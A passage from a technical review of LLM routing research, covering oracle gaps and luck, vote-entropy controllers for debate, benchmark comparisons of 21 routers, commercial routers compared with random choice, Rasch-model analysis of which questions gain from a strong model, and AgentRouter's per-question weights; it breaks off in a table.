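Zhou and colleagues also asked each model to read the question and name the strategy it should use, without any training. Qwen3-Max scored 42.4%, more than seven points below direct answering. It chose ReAct for 42% of the questions and ReCode for 22%, even for factual questions it could answer from memory. On MMLU, it scored 83% directly and 66% with ReAct. Qwen3-30B chose ReAct for 48% of the questions and scored five points lower than when it always used the best fixed strategy.

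A model that picks a strategy from a description has no record of how well it has done with each one. For example, Gemini could not infer from a MATH500 problem that its ReAct answers to such problems are almost always marked wrong. The router is trained on a few hundred examples, so it can learn this, whatever the cause.

GPT-5 has two conflicting scores for choosing its own strategy. The table of held-out scores gives 60.3%, the same as its score for direct answering, which would fit a run in which it always answered directly. The text gives 67.1%, and a separate table shows GPT-5 choosing direct answering for only 65% of the questions. If 67.1% is right, GPT-5 beat the trained router's 64.2% without any training in choosing strategies, although Zhou and colleagues write that every model trailed the router. The failure of self-selection is therefore well supported for the two Qwen models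 but uncertain for GPT-5.

### How luck widens the oracle gap

The oracle gaps above come from a single run of each strategy, so part of them may be luck, as in the earlier example of five agents tossing coins. Suppose that strategy m has a chance p_m of answering a certain question correctly and that the tries are independent. The oracle then succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_M)

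whereas a router that knew every chance exactly could only pick the strategy with the highest p_m. With five equally good strategies, the oracle's whole gain is luck, and its size depends on how hard the question is:

| Chance of each strategy | Best possible router | Oracle | Gap from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 31 points |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 53 points |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 47 points |
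| 90% | 90% | 100% | 10 points |

Real strategies use the same model and often fail together, which makes the effect smaller.

Random variation between samples can produce a large gap even when there is only one strategy. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Jie Hu (2026) sampled five programs from one model with one prompt for each task in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The first program was correct 72.3% of the time, and at least one of the five was correct 84.1% of the time. This gap of 11.7 points is nearly as large as the 12.4 points for GPT-5 when choosing among strategies. On GPQA, the five answers were identical in 88% of cases, and the gap was only 3.0 points.

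A method that checks the finished answers can benefit from some of this luck. Running the five programs on public test cases and keeping one that passed gained 8.1 of the 11.7 points. A router can't do this because it must choose before any program is written.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, compared the oracle with an ideal router that knows each model's chance of answering each question correctly. Eleven models answered each question 30 times at a low sampling temperature. The oracle scored 0.4 points higher than the ideal router on GSM8K, 3.5 on MATH and 5.1 on GPQA. These gaps are probably too small, because the highest of eleven estimated chances tends to be too high, which inflates the ideal router's score.

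Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, offer a test that a developer can run on stored answers. They trained five copies of one model that differed only in their random seed and collected 16 answers from each copy to 240 geometry problems. A copy solved a problem if at least 10% of its answers were right. An oracle that picked the best copy for each problem solved 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy. They then shuffled the right and wrong answers among the copies within each problem, which removes any real difference between the copies, and the gap was still 9.6 points on average. When they used eight answers per copy to pick the best copy for each problem and the other eight to score it, the gap fell to 2.0 points.

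Such a test can also detect real strengths. In a control, the team gave one copy an advantage that depended on a visible feature of the problem, and a router recovered about half of the oracle gap. Applying the test to strategies would require running each one several times per question. Zhou and colleagues ran each strategy once, so how much of their 19.3 points comes from luck is unknown. Choosing one fixed strategy per benchmark could gain about eight points, and that figure is less doubtful because it rests on differences over 50 to 100 questions at a time.

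*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) considers the best possible router that sees only what is available before the answers. Its performance lies between that of the best fixed choice and that of the oracle. Neither a large oracle gap nor a trained router's failure shows whether this best possible router would improve on the best fixed choice. In the paper's tests with eight models, the strongest router recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of the oracle gap, close to the 15% for strategies.

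### One answer, a vote or a debate

Hu and colleagues compared three strategies on Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, each with a limit of 960 generated tokens per question. The model could answer once, vote over three samples of up to 320 tokens, or hold a debate. In the debate, two agents each wrote an opening answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and a moderator gave the verdict, which makes seven calls. The team used 300 questions from MuSiQue, which need two to four facts from different passages, and 150 from GSM8K. Accuracy in %:

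| Dataset and model | Single answer | Vote of three | Debate | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 | 57.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 95.3 |

On MuSiQue, the oracle scores 14.0 points higher than the best fixed strategy with Llama and 13.7 points higher with Ministral. The best strategy differs between the two models and between the two datasets. Debate may do badly with Llama on GSM8K because opening answers are limited to 192 tokens, which is too few for some worked solutions.

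The strategies share the same limit but write different amounts. On MuSiQue, Llama's vote produced a median of 26 tokens per question, while its debate produced 518. Debate's small lead with Llama could therefore come from the extra writing rather than the exchange of arguments. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, held the number of reasoning tokens constant and found that a single agent matched or beat groups of agents on multi-hop questions.

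Much of the 14-point gap could also be luck. Llama's debate corrected 47 wrong votes and overturned 37 right ones. If debate and the vote were equally accurate on every question and differed only by chance, 84 differences would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time.

### Vote entropy

A router could use the vote itself to decide whether a debate is worthwhile. Hu and colleagues measure how much the samples disagree by their *vote entropy*:

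H = −Σ s_y · log₂(s_y)

where s_y is the share of the samples that gave answer y. With three samples, H can take only three values:

| Split of the three samples | Calculation | H |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | −1 · log₂(1) | 0 |
| Two against one | −(2/3) · log₂(2/3) − (1/3) · log₂(1/3) | 0.92 |
| All three differ | −3 · (1/3) · log₂(1/3) | 1.58 |

Their controller returns the vote unless H is above 1, in which case it starts a debate. With three samples, this happens exactly when all three answers differ. With more samples, the controller could also start a debate when one answer has a majority. For example, five samples that split three to one to one have an entropy of 1.37.

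The controller sent 25% of Llama's questions and 31% of Ministral's to a debate. It scored 45.0% with Llama, 1.3 points above the best fixed strategy, and 50.7% with Ministral, 1.7 points above. The 95% intervals for both gains include zero. Hu and colleagues report that the controller recovered 11% of the oracle gap with Llama and 19% with Ministral. Their oracle chooses only between vote and debate, because the controller never picks the single answer. It gains 12.3 points with Llama and 9.0 with Ministral, less than the full gap of 14 points. Against the full gap, the controller recovers about 10% and 12%.

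### Debate-safe and debate-useful questions

Hu and colleagues call a question debate-useful if debate would correct a wrong vote, and debate-safe if debate rarely turns a right vote into a wrong answer. They conclude that high entropy predicts which questions are debate-safe but not which are debate-useful. With Llama, debate turned a right vote into a wrong answer on 14% to 17% of the questions where at least two of the three samples agreed, but on only 2.7% of those where all three differed.

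The figure is low because the vote is right only 16% of the time when all three samples differ, so there are few right answers to lose. The next table gives the number of corrections out of all wrong votes and the number of losses out of all right votes. The totals for Ministral are calculated from rounded percentages and may be off by one.

| Model | Samples | Questions | Wrong votes corrected | Right votes spoiled |
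|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | All agree | 127 | 17 of 61 (28%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |
| Llama | Two against one | 99 | 14 of 56 (25%) | 17 of 43 (40%) |
| Llama | All differ | 74 | 16 of 62 (26%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Ministral | All agree | 98 | 5 of 25 (20%) | 8 of 73 (11%) |
| Ministral | Two against one | 109 | 8 of 52 (15%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Ministral | All differ | 93 | 14 of 75 (19%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |

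Llama's debates correct about a quarter of the wrong votes and Ministral's about a sixth to a fifth, however much the samples disagree. When all of Ministral's samples differ, debate changes half of the right votes to wrong answers. It still improves overall accuracy on these questions because most of the votes are already wrong. Entropy is therefore useful for estimating how likely the vote is to be wrong, but it is a poor guide to whether a debate would correct a wrong vote.

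This also explains why learned controllers did no better. Hu and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a set of decision trees on the entropy, the winning margin, and the lengths of the question and its passages. The trees never chose a debate, probably because debates had corrected the vote on at most 16% of the questions, so the trees scored the same as always voting. The logistic regression with all four inputs scored 1.4 points below the best fixed strategy for Llama and 1.3 points above it for Ministral.

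Three samples can all agree, two can agree, or all can differ, so a controller that uses only this split chooses a strategy for three groups of questions. For Llama, debate gains 14 questions when all samples differ and loses 1 and 3 in the other two groups. The threshold already makes the best choice in each group, so no rule that uses the split alone could have scored more than 45.0% on these questions.

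The threshold misses many useful debates. With Llama, 47 debates corrected a wrong vote, of which 17 followed a unanimous vote and 14 followed a two-to-one split. The abstract mistakenly describes all 31 of these (66% of the 47) as following unanimous votes.

Unanimous mistakes are common in other tests of small models. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question on GPQA. Among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama-3-8B's only 28.6%. A controller that continued sampling only when eight initial samples disagreed scored no higher than a plain vote over all 64, though it used about a third fewer samples.

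### Asking the model to doubt itself

Disagreement can't reveal a unanimous mistake, so Hu and colleagues tried a different signal. For each of the 127 questions on which Llama's samples agreed, they showed the model its own answer and asked it to give one reason the answer might be wrong, then either change or keep it. If the model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, its decision could show where a debate is needed.

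Llama changed its answer on all 127 questions, including the 66 it had answered correctly. Debate would have helped on 17 of the 127 questions, or 13.4%. Because Llama always changed its answer, a change doesn't help identify the questions where debate would be useful.

The model may change its answer whenever it is challenged, or it may only have been following the prompt, which required a reason for doubt and mentioned changing the answer before keeping it. Asking why the answer might be *right* would help distinguish these explanations, but Hu and colleagues did not test this. They also tried only one wording and one model, so a better probe may exist.

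### What debate adds to a vote

The small and uneven gains from debate in these results agree with other work. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found on seven benchmarks that majority voting accounts for most of the improvement that earlier studies had credited to debate. They also model debate as a random process in which each agent's belief shifts after it reads what the others wrote. In this model, the expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round, so debate helps only if something pushes the shifts towards the truth, such as a reliable way to check an argument.

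Agents in a debate tend to agree eventually, mostly on the answer that started ahead. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), at least 94% of the groups that started in disagreement were unanimous after twelve rounds, compared with about 36% when each agent only reconsidered its own answer. Of the groups that started at two against one and became unanimous, 73% to 83% settled on the original majority's answer. A developer who treats agreement after a debate as evidence of correctness would therefore be overconfident.

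Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested teams of ten copies of a 7B or 8B model on hard mathematics and science questions. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting each copy revise its answer alone, with equal or lower accuracy. The copies had no distinct roles, unlike the two debaters and the judge in AgentRouter's pool, so the result may not apply to that design.

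A model's confidence in its first answer can be a better guide than the disagreement between samples. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), a model classified how the parts of an argument relate, and a debate could then overturn its decision. Where the model's confidence margin was below 0.6, the debate corrected 54 decisions and had a clear net benefit. Where the margin was above 0.8, 62% of the debate's 49 changes were for the worse. The system therefore starts a debate only when the first answer is uncertain. This rule misses confident mistakes, which Hu and colleagues' controller also could not find.

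## Many routers compared under the same conditions

Most of the new routers described so far beat their competitors by a few points, and in each case the team behind the new router also set up the competitors. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods using the same pools of models and the same training and test questions. The best methods scored almost the same, and all of them scored far below the oracle. A later test of commercial routers found none that did better than choosing at random between two good models.

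### 21 methods on five benchmarks

Eighteen of the methods represent designs proposed between 2023 and 2026, and the other three are simpler baselines. Some predict whether each model will be right, some compare models in pairs, and some look up similar past questions. Every method picks a single model per question. The comparison does not include AgentRouter or GraphRouter.

These routers use an encoder to turn each question into a list of numbers. Lu and colleagues tried six encoders, which produce 384 to 1,024 numbers per question, and tuned every method on validation questions. They used four existing benchmarks and built a fifth, Nine-by-30k, by running nine models on about 31,000 questions from 57 datasets, including HotpotQA and NewsQA. The test sets have 3,000 to 10,950 questions, compared with AgentRouter's 100. The table shows the accuracy of seven of the 21 methods, in percent,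 averaged over the encoders. Each oracle score is the best router's score plus the published gap.

| Method | RouterBench | Nine-by-30k | EmbedLLM | R2-Bench | SPROUT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zooter | 80.4 | 68.4 | 67.5 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 77.0 |
| kNN | 80.4 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 82.1 | 86.8 | 77.0 |
| KMeans | 80.4 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 81.9 | 86.6 | 76.8 |
| Small neural network | 80.3 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 81.4 | 86.1 | 76.5 |
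| RouterDC | 80.2 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 73.8 |
| IRT-Router | 77.5 | 66.5 | 52.1 | 81.0 | 84.8 | 72.4 |
| HybridLLM | 71.7 | 60.5 | 46.9 | 74.0 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| Oracle | 92 | 83 | 98 | 95 | 98 | 93 |

The top five methods on each benchmark differ by 0.22 points on average, and no difference among them was statistically significant. Zooter, which has the highest average, is trained using the KL divergence, like AgentRouter. It leads kNN, which involves no training, by 0.06 points. Even the best combinations of method and encoder are 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

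The routers' lead over the best single model is also small on most benchmarks. On RouterBench, two quite different methods score exactly 80.27 with several encoders, presumably because they always pick the same model, and kNN scores only 0.12 points higher. If repeated scores also indicate the best single model on the other benchmarks, kNN leads it by about 1 point on Nine-by-30k and R2-Bench, 2 on SPROUT and 6 on EmbedLLM, whose pool has 112 models.

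LLMRouterBench, a separate comparison with 33 models and 21 datasets, included GraphRouter. Shihab and colleagues quote the benchmark's averages as 68.0 for the best single model, 70.3 for GraphRouter, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for the oracle.

### Copying from similar questions

The name kNN stands for "k nearest neighbours". The router finds the k training questions whose embeddings are closest to the new question and averages each model's scores on them:

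ŝ(q, m) = (1/k) · Σ s(q_i, m) over the k nearest questions q_i

The router picks the model with the highest average score on the stored questions nearest to the new one. If model A was right on 71 of the 100 nearest questions and model B on 64, the router picks A. To add a model, a developer only has to run it on the stored questions.

*Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) had already compared kNN with more elaborate routers, scoring each by the area under its quality-cost curve, on a scale up to 100. On average over ten sets of models and questions, kNN with 100 neighbours scored 52.7, linear regression 53.1, a graph network 51.8 and an attention-based network 50.2. Random choice scored 40.4 and the oracle 64.9. kNN took 66 seconds to route all the RouterBench questions on a CPU, while the graph network took about 870 seconds on a GPU.

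When Li trained each router on one dataset and tested it on others, kNN lost 2.6 points, the graph network lost 3.8, and a method that learns an embedding for each model, like RouteLLM's, lost 6.7.

With 10 neighbours instead of 100, the kNN average fell from 52.7 to 49.2, and kNN did worse than random choice on one set of models. Lu and colleagues used 750 neighbours on their largest training set. An average over hundreds of questions measures how well a model does on a kind of question, but it can give little information about the specific question being routed. AgentRouter trains on 500 questions per dataset, so 100 neighbours would be a fifth of the training set.

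### Strong in general, or right on this question

Lu and colleagues conclude that routers learn which models are strong overall but little about which model will answer a particular question correctly. Their routers chose the strongest model far more often than any other, and about as often on hard questions as on the rest. On the hard questions, however, the right answers came from many different models.

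They measure the quality of a router's ranking by its *concordance*. For each question, they form every pair of a model that was right and a model that was wrong. Concordance is the share of these pairs, over all questions, in which the router gave the right model the higher score, with ties counting half. Suppose a router gives four models the same scores on three questions:

| Model | Router's score | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
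|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right | wrong | right |
| B | 0.7 | wrong | wrong | right |
| C | 0.6 | right | wrong | right |
| D | 0.4 | wrong | right | right |

Question 1 has four pairs, and the router orders three of them correctly (A over B, A over D and C over D). Question 2 has three pairs, and the router orders all of them incorrectly. Question 3 has none, because every model was right. The concordance is 3/7, or 0.43, although the router picks A each time and is right on two of the three questions.

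Random scores would give 0.5. On Nine-by-30k, kNN scored 0.665 and 11 other routers scored between 0.637 and 0.667. No router beat kNN by more than 0.006 on any benchmark. A fixed ranking of the models would also score above 0.5, because strong models are right more often, so only part of the 0.665 can come from knowledge of the individual question. The measure also gives hard questions less influence. With nine models, a question contributes 20 pairs if four models answer it correctly, but only 8 if one does.

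Lu and colleagues call a question hard if at most three models answer it correctly, or at most 30% of the pool where that is more. Their figures fit together only if questions that no model answered are left out. Hard questions are a minority on every benchmark but account for most of the oracle gap:

| Benchmark | Hard questions | Their share of the oracle gap | kNN's accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|
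| RouterBench | 13% | 64% | 48% |
| SPROUT | 9% | 53% | 33% |
| R2-Bench | 16% | 68% | 48% |
| Nine-by-30k | 14% | 65% | 34% |
| EmbedLLM | 43% | 81% | 44% |

Some of this concentration would occur even with random routing. A router that picked at random from nine models would fail 89% of the time when one model is right and 11% of the time when eight are, so it would also lose most of its points on hard questions. Accuracy on hard questions is more informative: on those in Nine-by-30k, a random pick would succeed 11% to 33% of the time, depending on whether one, two or three models are right, and kNN succeeds 34% of the time.

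Two routers could pick different models on up to 70% of the questions, but the median difference in accuracy between two routers was only 0.3 to 0.6 points. When they picked different models, exactly one of them was right in about 10% to 23% of cases, and each router was the right one nearly as often as the other.

### How far the type of task goes

If routers mostly learn averages, a table that assigns one model to each type of task should do nearly as well. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, tested this on 14 recent models and 294 questions, covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. The best single model failed on 29 questions that some other model answered correctly in two separate runs. A table with one model per task type recovered 21 of the 29, and splitting it by language recovered two more, which left only six for a router that reads the individual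 question.

These numbers are biased in the table's favour, because Lee chose its entries and scored them on the same questions. Each task type also comes from a single dataset, so the table may reflect quirks of the datasets. LLMRouterBench reports a similar result on a larger scale, where choosing the best model for each dataset with hindsight scored 73.1, higher than any router.

Lee ran everything twice with the sampling temperature at 0, and 5.4% of the individual results still changed between right and wrong. The changes went both ways in almost equal numbers, so averages moved much less. One of the leading models answered 249 questions correctly in one run and 252 in the other, a difference of one point, which is as large as many of the leads that router papers report.

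A router that has learned task types should perform poorly on unfamiliar ones. When cost was ignored, no router in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) beat the best single model on questions unlike those in training.

### More training data and repeated answers

The plateau might mean only that routers need better training. Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set of Nine-by-30k from 23,027 to 302,371 questions, tripled the size of the encoder, and let training adjust the encoder as well as the router (fine-tuning). They applied these changes to eight routers, separately and together:

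| Change | Average accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.14% | – |
| Larger encoder | 68.27% | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.56% | 0.42 |
| More data | 68.61% | 0.47 |
| More data and fine-tuning | 69.33% | 1.19 |
| All three | 69.38% | 1.24 |

Thirteen times as much data, a larger encoder and fine-tuning together add 1.24 points, almost none of which comes from the larger encoder. The eight routers still average 13.3 points below the oracle. kNN, which cannot be fine-tuned, also scored 69.38% with the larger dataset and encoder.

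Luck seems to explain little of the oracle gap between models, though it can explain much of the gap for strategies. The team collected ten answers from each of the nine models to each of the 5,000 test questions and counted a model as right on a question if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and 93% of the gap remained.

This rules out isolated lucky answers as the main cause, but majority labels can still overstate what a router could gain. If two models each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, an oracle using majority labels from very many answers would score 100%, while no router could expect more than 60%. The team also kept the router's accuracy from the single answers instead of rescoring its choices. Averaging each model's ten answers for both the oracle and the router would give a fairer estimate of the gap between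 them.

### Commercial routers against a random choice

Wang, White and colleagues at the company Fastino Labs tested six commercial routers in 14 settings (*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, October 2026). They sent each router 800 questions in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and office work, and recorded which model it chose. They then generated the answers themselves so that prices and settings were the same for all routers.

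Their baseline chooses at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was only 1.6 points more accurate, and Gemini cost 96% less. If the random router picks Opus 5 with probability p, its expected accuracy and cost are

accuracy = p · a_Opus + (1 − p) · a_Gemini

cost = p · c_Opus + (1 − p) · c_Gemini

so p can be set to match the cost of any router in between. OpenRouter's medium setting, for example, cost $43 per thousand questions and was right on 76.1% of them. Gemini cost about $6 and Opus 5 about $139, so a random router with the same cost sends roughly 28% of the questions to Opus 5. Its expected accuracy is 81.6%.

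| Router | Settings | Accuracy compared with the random router, in points |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | −1.0 |
| Nadir | 2 | −1.8 to −1.4 |
| OpenRouter | 6 | −8.8 to −2.0 |
| Azure | 2 | −8.4 to −2.2 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | −8.8 to −4.1 |
| Orca | 1 | −10.5 |

No setting beat the random router. Only vLLM's result was close enough to the random router's that the difference could be due to chance, and the team had fitted vLLM's router to its own training questions.

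The random router had some advantages. The team picked its two models knowing how 26 models had scored, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had come out less than two weeks before the test, so some routers did not offer it yet. When Wang and colleagues restricted the random router to models that each commercial router could have used, five settings did not differ from it by more than chance could explain, and the other nine were still worse. Some routers also have other aims. OpenRouter's, for instance, favours the models that its users call most often for a type of task. The router from the team's own company, which predicts difficulty from the internal activations of a 27B model, did no better than random choice either, which makes a bias towards the company's product less likely.

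Orca did poorly here, but its developers report in *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) that it came second on the public leaderboard RouterArena in May 2026. It scored 72.08, against 70.31 for always calling DeepSeek-chat. That version chose among ten models, while the one that Wang and colleagues tested had 187 and used 96 of them. The comparisons also differ. Orca's router was 5.3 points more accurate than DeepSeek-chat but cost ten times as much. The leaderboard merges accuracy and cost into one score, which doesn't show whether a random mix of two models at Orca's price would have done equally well.

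Bao and colleagues also found that rewording a question changed the chosen model in 16.7% of cases, because the top models' scores were often nearly tied. A rule that settles near-ties in favour of the model with the better average cut this to 2.4% and lowered the leaderboard score by only 0.9 points.

### Which questions deserve the strong model

Benchmarks usually judge routers by the accuracy they reach for a given cost. A router that aims for this uses a score like Route-to-Reason's, predicted accuracy minus λ times predicted cost. With a cheap and a strong model, it chooses the strong one whenever

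(a_strong − a_cheap) / (c_strong − c_cheap) > λ

The left-hand side is the number of extra right answers per extra dollar. It is often low for hard questions, even though they seem the obvious ones to send to the strong model.

The *Rasch model*, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for school and intelligence tests, makes this precise. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty d, and the chance of a right answer is

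P(right) = σ(θ − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. With a strong model of ability θ₁ and a cheap one of ability θ₂, the gain from using the strong one is

g(d) = σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

If θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 1, the chances are:

| Difficulty d | Strong model | Cheap model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
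| 2 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 3 | 50% | 12% | 38 points |
| 5 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |

The gain is largest at d = 2, midway between the two abilities. To see that this always holds, take the derivative:

g′(d) = σ′(θ₂ − d) − σ′(θ₁ − d)

The slope σ′ of the curve is largest at 0 and falls equally on both sides. The two terms therefore cancel only when θ₁ and θ₂ are equally far from d, at the midpoint d = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2. Below the midpoint, d is closer to θ₂, so the σ′(θ₂ − d) term is larger and the gain rises as d increases. Above it, the gain falls. Both models succeed on very easy questions and fail on very hard ones, so the strong model adds almost nothing in either case.

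Accounting for cost makes the hardest questions even less worth sending to the strong model, because their answers tend to be longer. If the strong model costs an extra $0.05 on the question with d = 1, $0.10 at d = 2 and $0.30 at d = 5, it gives 7.6, 4.6 and 0.3 extra right answers per dollar, respectively.

Measurements mostly agree with the derivation. Wang and colleagues let a router send a fifth of the questions to Opus 5 and the rest to the much weaker gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when Opus 5 received the questions between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty than when it received the hardest fifth. The same pattern appeared on three other sets of models and questions, but not on RouterBench.

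### Flaws in scoring by cost and accuracy

Whether this is a flaw depends on what users want. If only right answers matter, money spent on questions neither model answers correctly is wasted. Wang and colleagues think users would want the stronger model to attempt such questions anyway, but they acknowledge this is a judgement and treat their correction as optional.

Their objection to rewarding short answers is stronger. Every question counts equally towards accuracy, but long answers cost more, so a router can improve its score by using the strong model where answers are short. In the experiment with gpt-oss-20b, sending the fifth of questions with the shortest answers to Opus 5 gave 59.5% accuracy for about $1 per thousand questions. Sending the hardest fifth instead gave 1.6 points more but cost over 60 times as much. Questions with longer answers tend to be harder, yet five of the 14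 commercial settings showed a statistically significant tendency to send them to cheaper models.

A router can also score well by recognising which dataset a question comes from. Most of the commercial routers sent nearly all of a dataset's questions, easy or hard, to one model. The team used Goodman and Kruskal's gamma to measure whether harder questions went to more able models. Like concordance, gamma counts pairs in the right order, but it runs from −1 to 1. No commercial setting had a gamma above 0.20, and the values within single datasets were mostly close to 0.

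Wang and colleagues propose three corrections:

- charge every answer at its model's average cost, so that short answers bring no advantage;
- judge predictions of difficulty within each dataset;
- for questions that at least half the models fail, count how often the router uses the strong model, and measure accuracy and cost only on the rest.

Under these rules, the paper's own router sent hard questions to Opus 5 more often than random choice did, provided its training had covered the same categories of question. For unfamiliar categories, the difference was mostly within the range expected by chance.

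### What carries over to weighted votes

Both studies tested routers that pick one model, and neither used weighted votes or included strategies such as debate. But AgentRouter makes the same kind of prediction, since it scores its agents without using their answers. It probably also tends to learn averages, which would fit its narrow lead over the best single agent. Zhang and colleagues could check this without new model calls by using kNN to find similar training questions, averaging each agent's F1 on them, and weighting the vote by those averages. If this matched AgentRouter's performance, the graph would add little.

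The plateau may not apply to votes. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers need evidence from the models' attempts at a question, and a vote uses such evidence because its result depends on how far the answers agree. It is unclear how much this helps. Shihab and colleagues tried methods that query all eight of their models, including an unweighted vote. The best of these, a checker that reads the answers, scored 89.3% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, against 88.7% for the best router, but it did not beat the best router elsewhere. Voting brought no detectable gain among the five near-identical models that Cakiroglu and colleagues trained. Neither team tested weights that a router had learned for each question.

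Under the Rasch model, an agent of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(θ − d), so its log-odds of being right are θ − d. These log-odds are the best voting weights for independent agents on two-answer questions, so the best weights change with difficulty even if no agent specialises in anything. For example, suppose a pool has one agent of ability 3 and three of ability 1. On a question with d = −1, the weights are 4 for the strong agent and 2 for each weak one, so the three weak agents together should outvote the strong one. With d = 0.5, the weights are 2.5 and 0.5, and the strong agent should win. A router that only picks one agent would choose the strong one both times. However, the best vote in this pool is never more than about one percentage point more accurate than the strong agent alone, and the commercial test suggests that difficulty is hard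 to predict.

Any vote should be compared with baselines of equal cost. A vote of AgentRouter's full pool takes at least 44 model calls, so a fair baseline would spend the same amount on a stronger model or on repeated answers from the best agent. Adding a cost penalty to the soft target would have the same flaws as cost scoring, since expensive strategies such as debate would get less weight on questions with long answers, even where they help most.

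Pools of strategies may also be easier to route than pools of models. *VidRouteBench* (2026) tested routing among settings of video generators and found that the best setting for a prompt was partly predictable. A router gained 0.188 of the 0.642 points between the best fixed choice and the oracle, while a control with shuffled labels gained 0.010. The same analysis of twelve language models found almost nothing to predict. The paper suggests that one can often tell from a prompt whether a cheap setting will be good enough. One might similarly be able to tell from a question whether it needs a debate or only a direct answer, but this remains uncertain because the evidence comes from video and the strategy routers described earlier made only small gains.

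## Checking the weights on three published questions

The large comparisons suggest that routers mostly learn which models are strong on average and little about the individual question. AgentRouter's weights for single questions can show whether the same is true of its router. For each of three questions, Zhang and colleagues publish the reference answer, the system's answer, and the four highest-weighted and four lowest-weighted agents with their weights. An equal split among the 24 agents would give each a weight of 0.042.

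### The highest and lowest weights

The first two questions seem to be about CNN articles, so they probably come from NewsQA. The third compares two films, as many 2Wiki questions do. The F1 scores below are calculated from the published answers, assuming the standard SQuAD script.

The first question, which is ungrammatical, asks what the British singer Gary uses. The reference answer is "iPhone apps":

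| Agent | Answer | F1 | Weight | Multiple of equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, raw | iPhone apps | 1 | 0.0621 | 1.49 |
| gpt-oss-20b, debate | iPhone apps | 1 | 0.0600 | 1.44 |
| gpt-oss-20b, raw | iPhone apps | 1 | 0.0598 | 1.43 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ReAct with reflection | iPhone apps | 1 | 0.0597 | 1.43 |
| Mixtral, chain-of-thought | iPhone/music | 0 | 0.0049 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral, self-consistency | iPhone, keyboard, microphone | 0.4 | 0.0044 | 0.11 |
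| Mixtral, raw | iPhone/keyboard | 0 | 0.0043 | 0.10 |
| Mixtral, debate | iPhone, keyboard, Twitter | 0.4 | 0.0038 | 0.09 |

The Mixtral agents' scores depend on punctuation. The script deletes a slash without adding a space, so "iPhone/keyboard" becomes one word, "iphonekeyboard", and matches nothing. The answers with commas keep "iphone" as a separate word and get partial credit. By this measure, the agent with the lowest weight gave a better answer than the agent with the next-lowest weight.

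The second question asks what caused an accident, and the reference answer is "the bus lost control on a curve":

| Agent | Answer | F1 | Weight | Multiple of equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, chain-of-thought | the bus lost control on a curve | 1 | 0.0810 | 1.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ReAct with reflection | the bus lost control on a curve | 1 | 0.0793 | 1.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raw | the bus lost control on a curve | 1 | 0.0782 | 1.88 |
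| Qwen2.5-7B, debate | the bus lost control on a curve | 1 | 0.0715 | 1.72 |
| Mixtral, raw | unknown | 0 | 0.0054 | 0.13 |
| Mixtral, self-consistency | Lost control on curve | 0.89 | 0.0053 | 0.13 |
| Mixtral, summary | Bus left highway, rolled over | 0.2 | 0.0052 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral, debate | Bus left highway, rolled over | 0.2 | 0.0036 | 0.09 |

Here the router undervalued a good answer. Mixtral with self-consistency had an F1 of 0.89, so its soft target would be 64% of a fully correct agent's, but its weight was only 7% of the highest.

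The third question asks which of two films, *The Fatal Mistake* and *The Devil's Hairpin*, had the director who died later. The reference answer is "The Devil's Hairpin":

| Agent | Answer | F1 | Weight | Multiple of equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, chain-of-thought | The Devil's Hairpin | 1 | 0.1248 | 3.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b, self-consistency | The Devil's Hairpin | 1 | 0.1240 | 2.98 |
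| gpt-oss-20b, raw | The Devil's Hairpin | 1 | 0.1233 | 2.96 |
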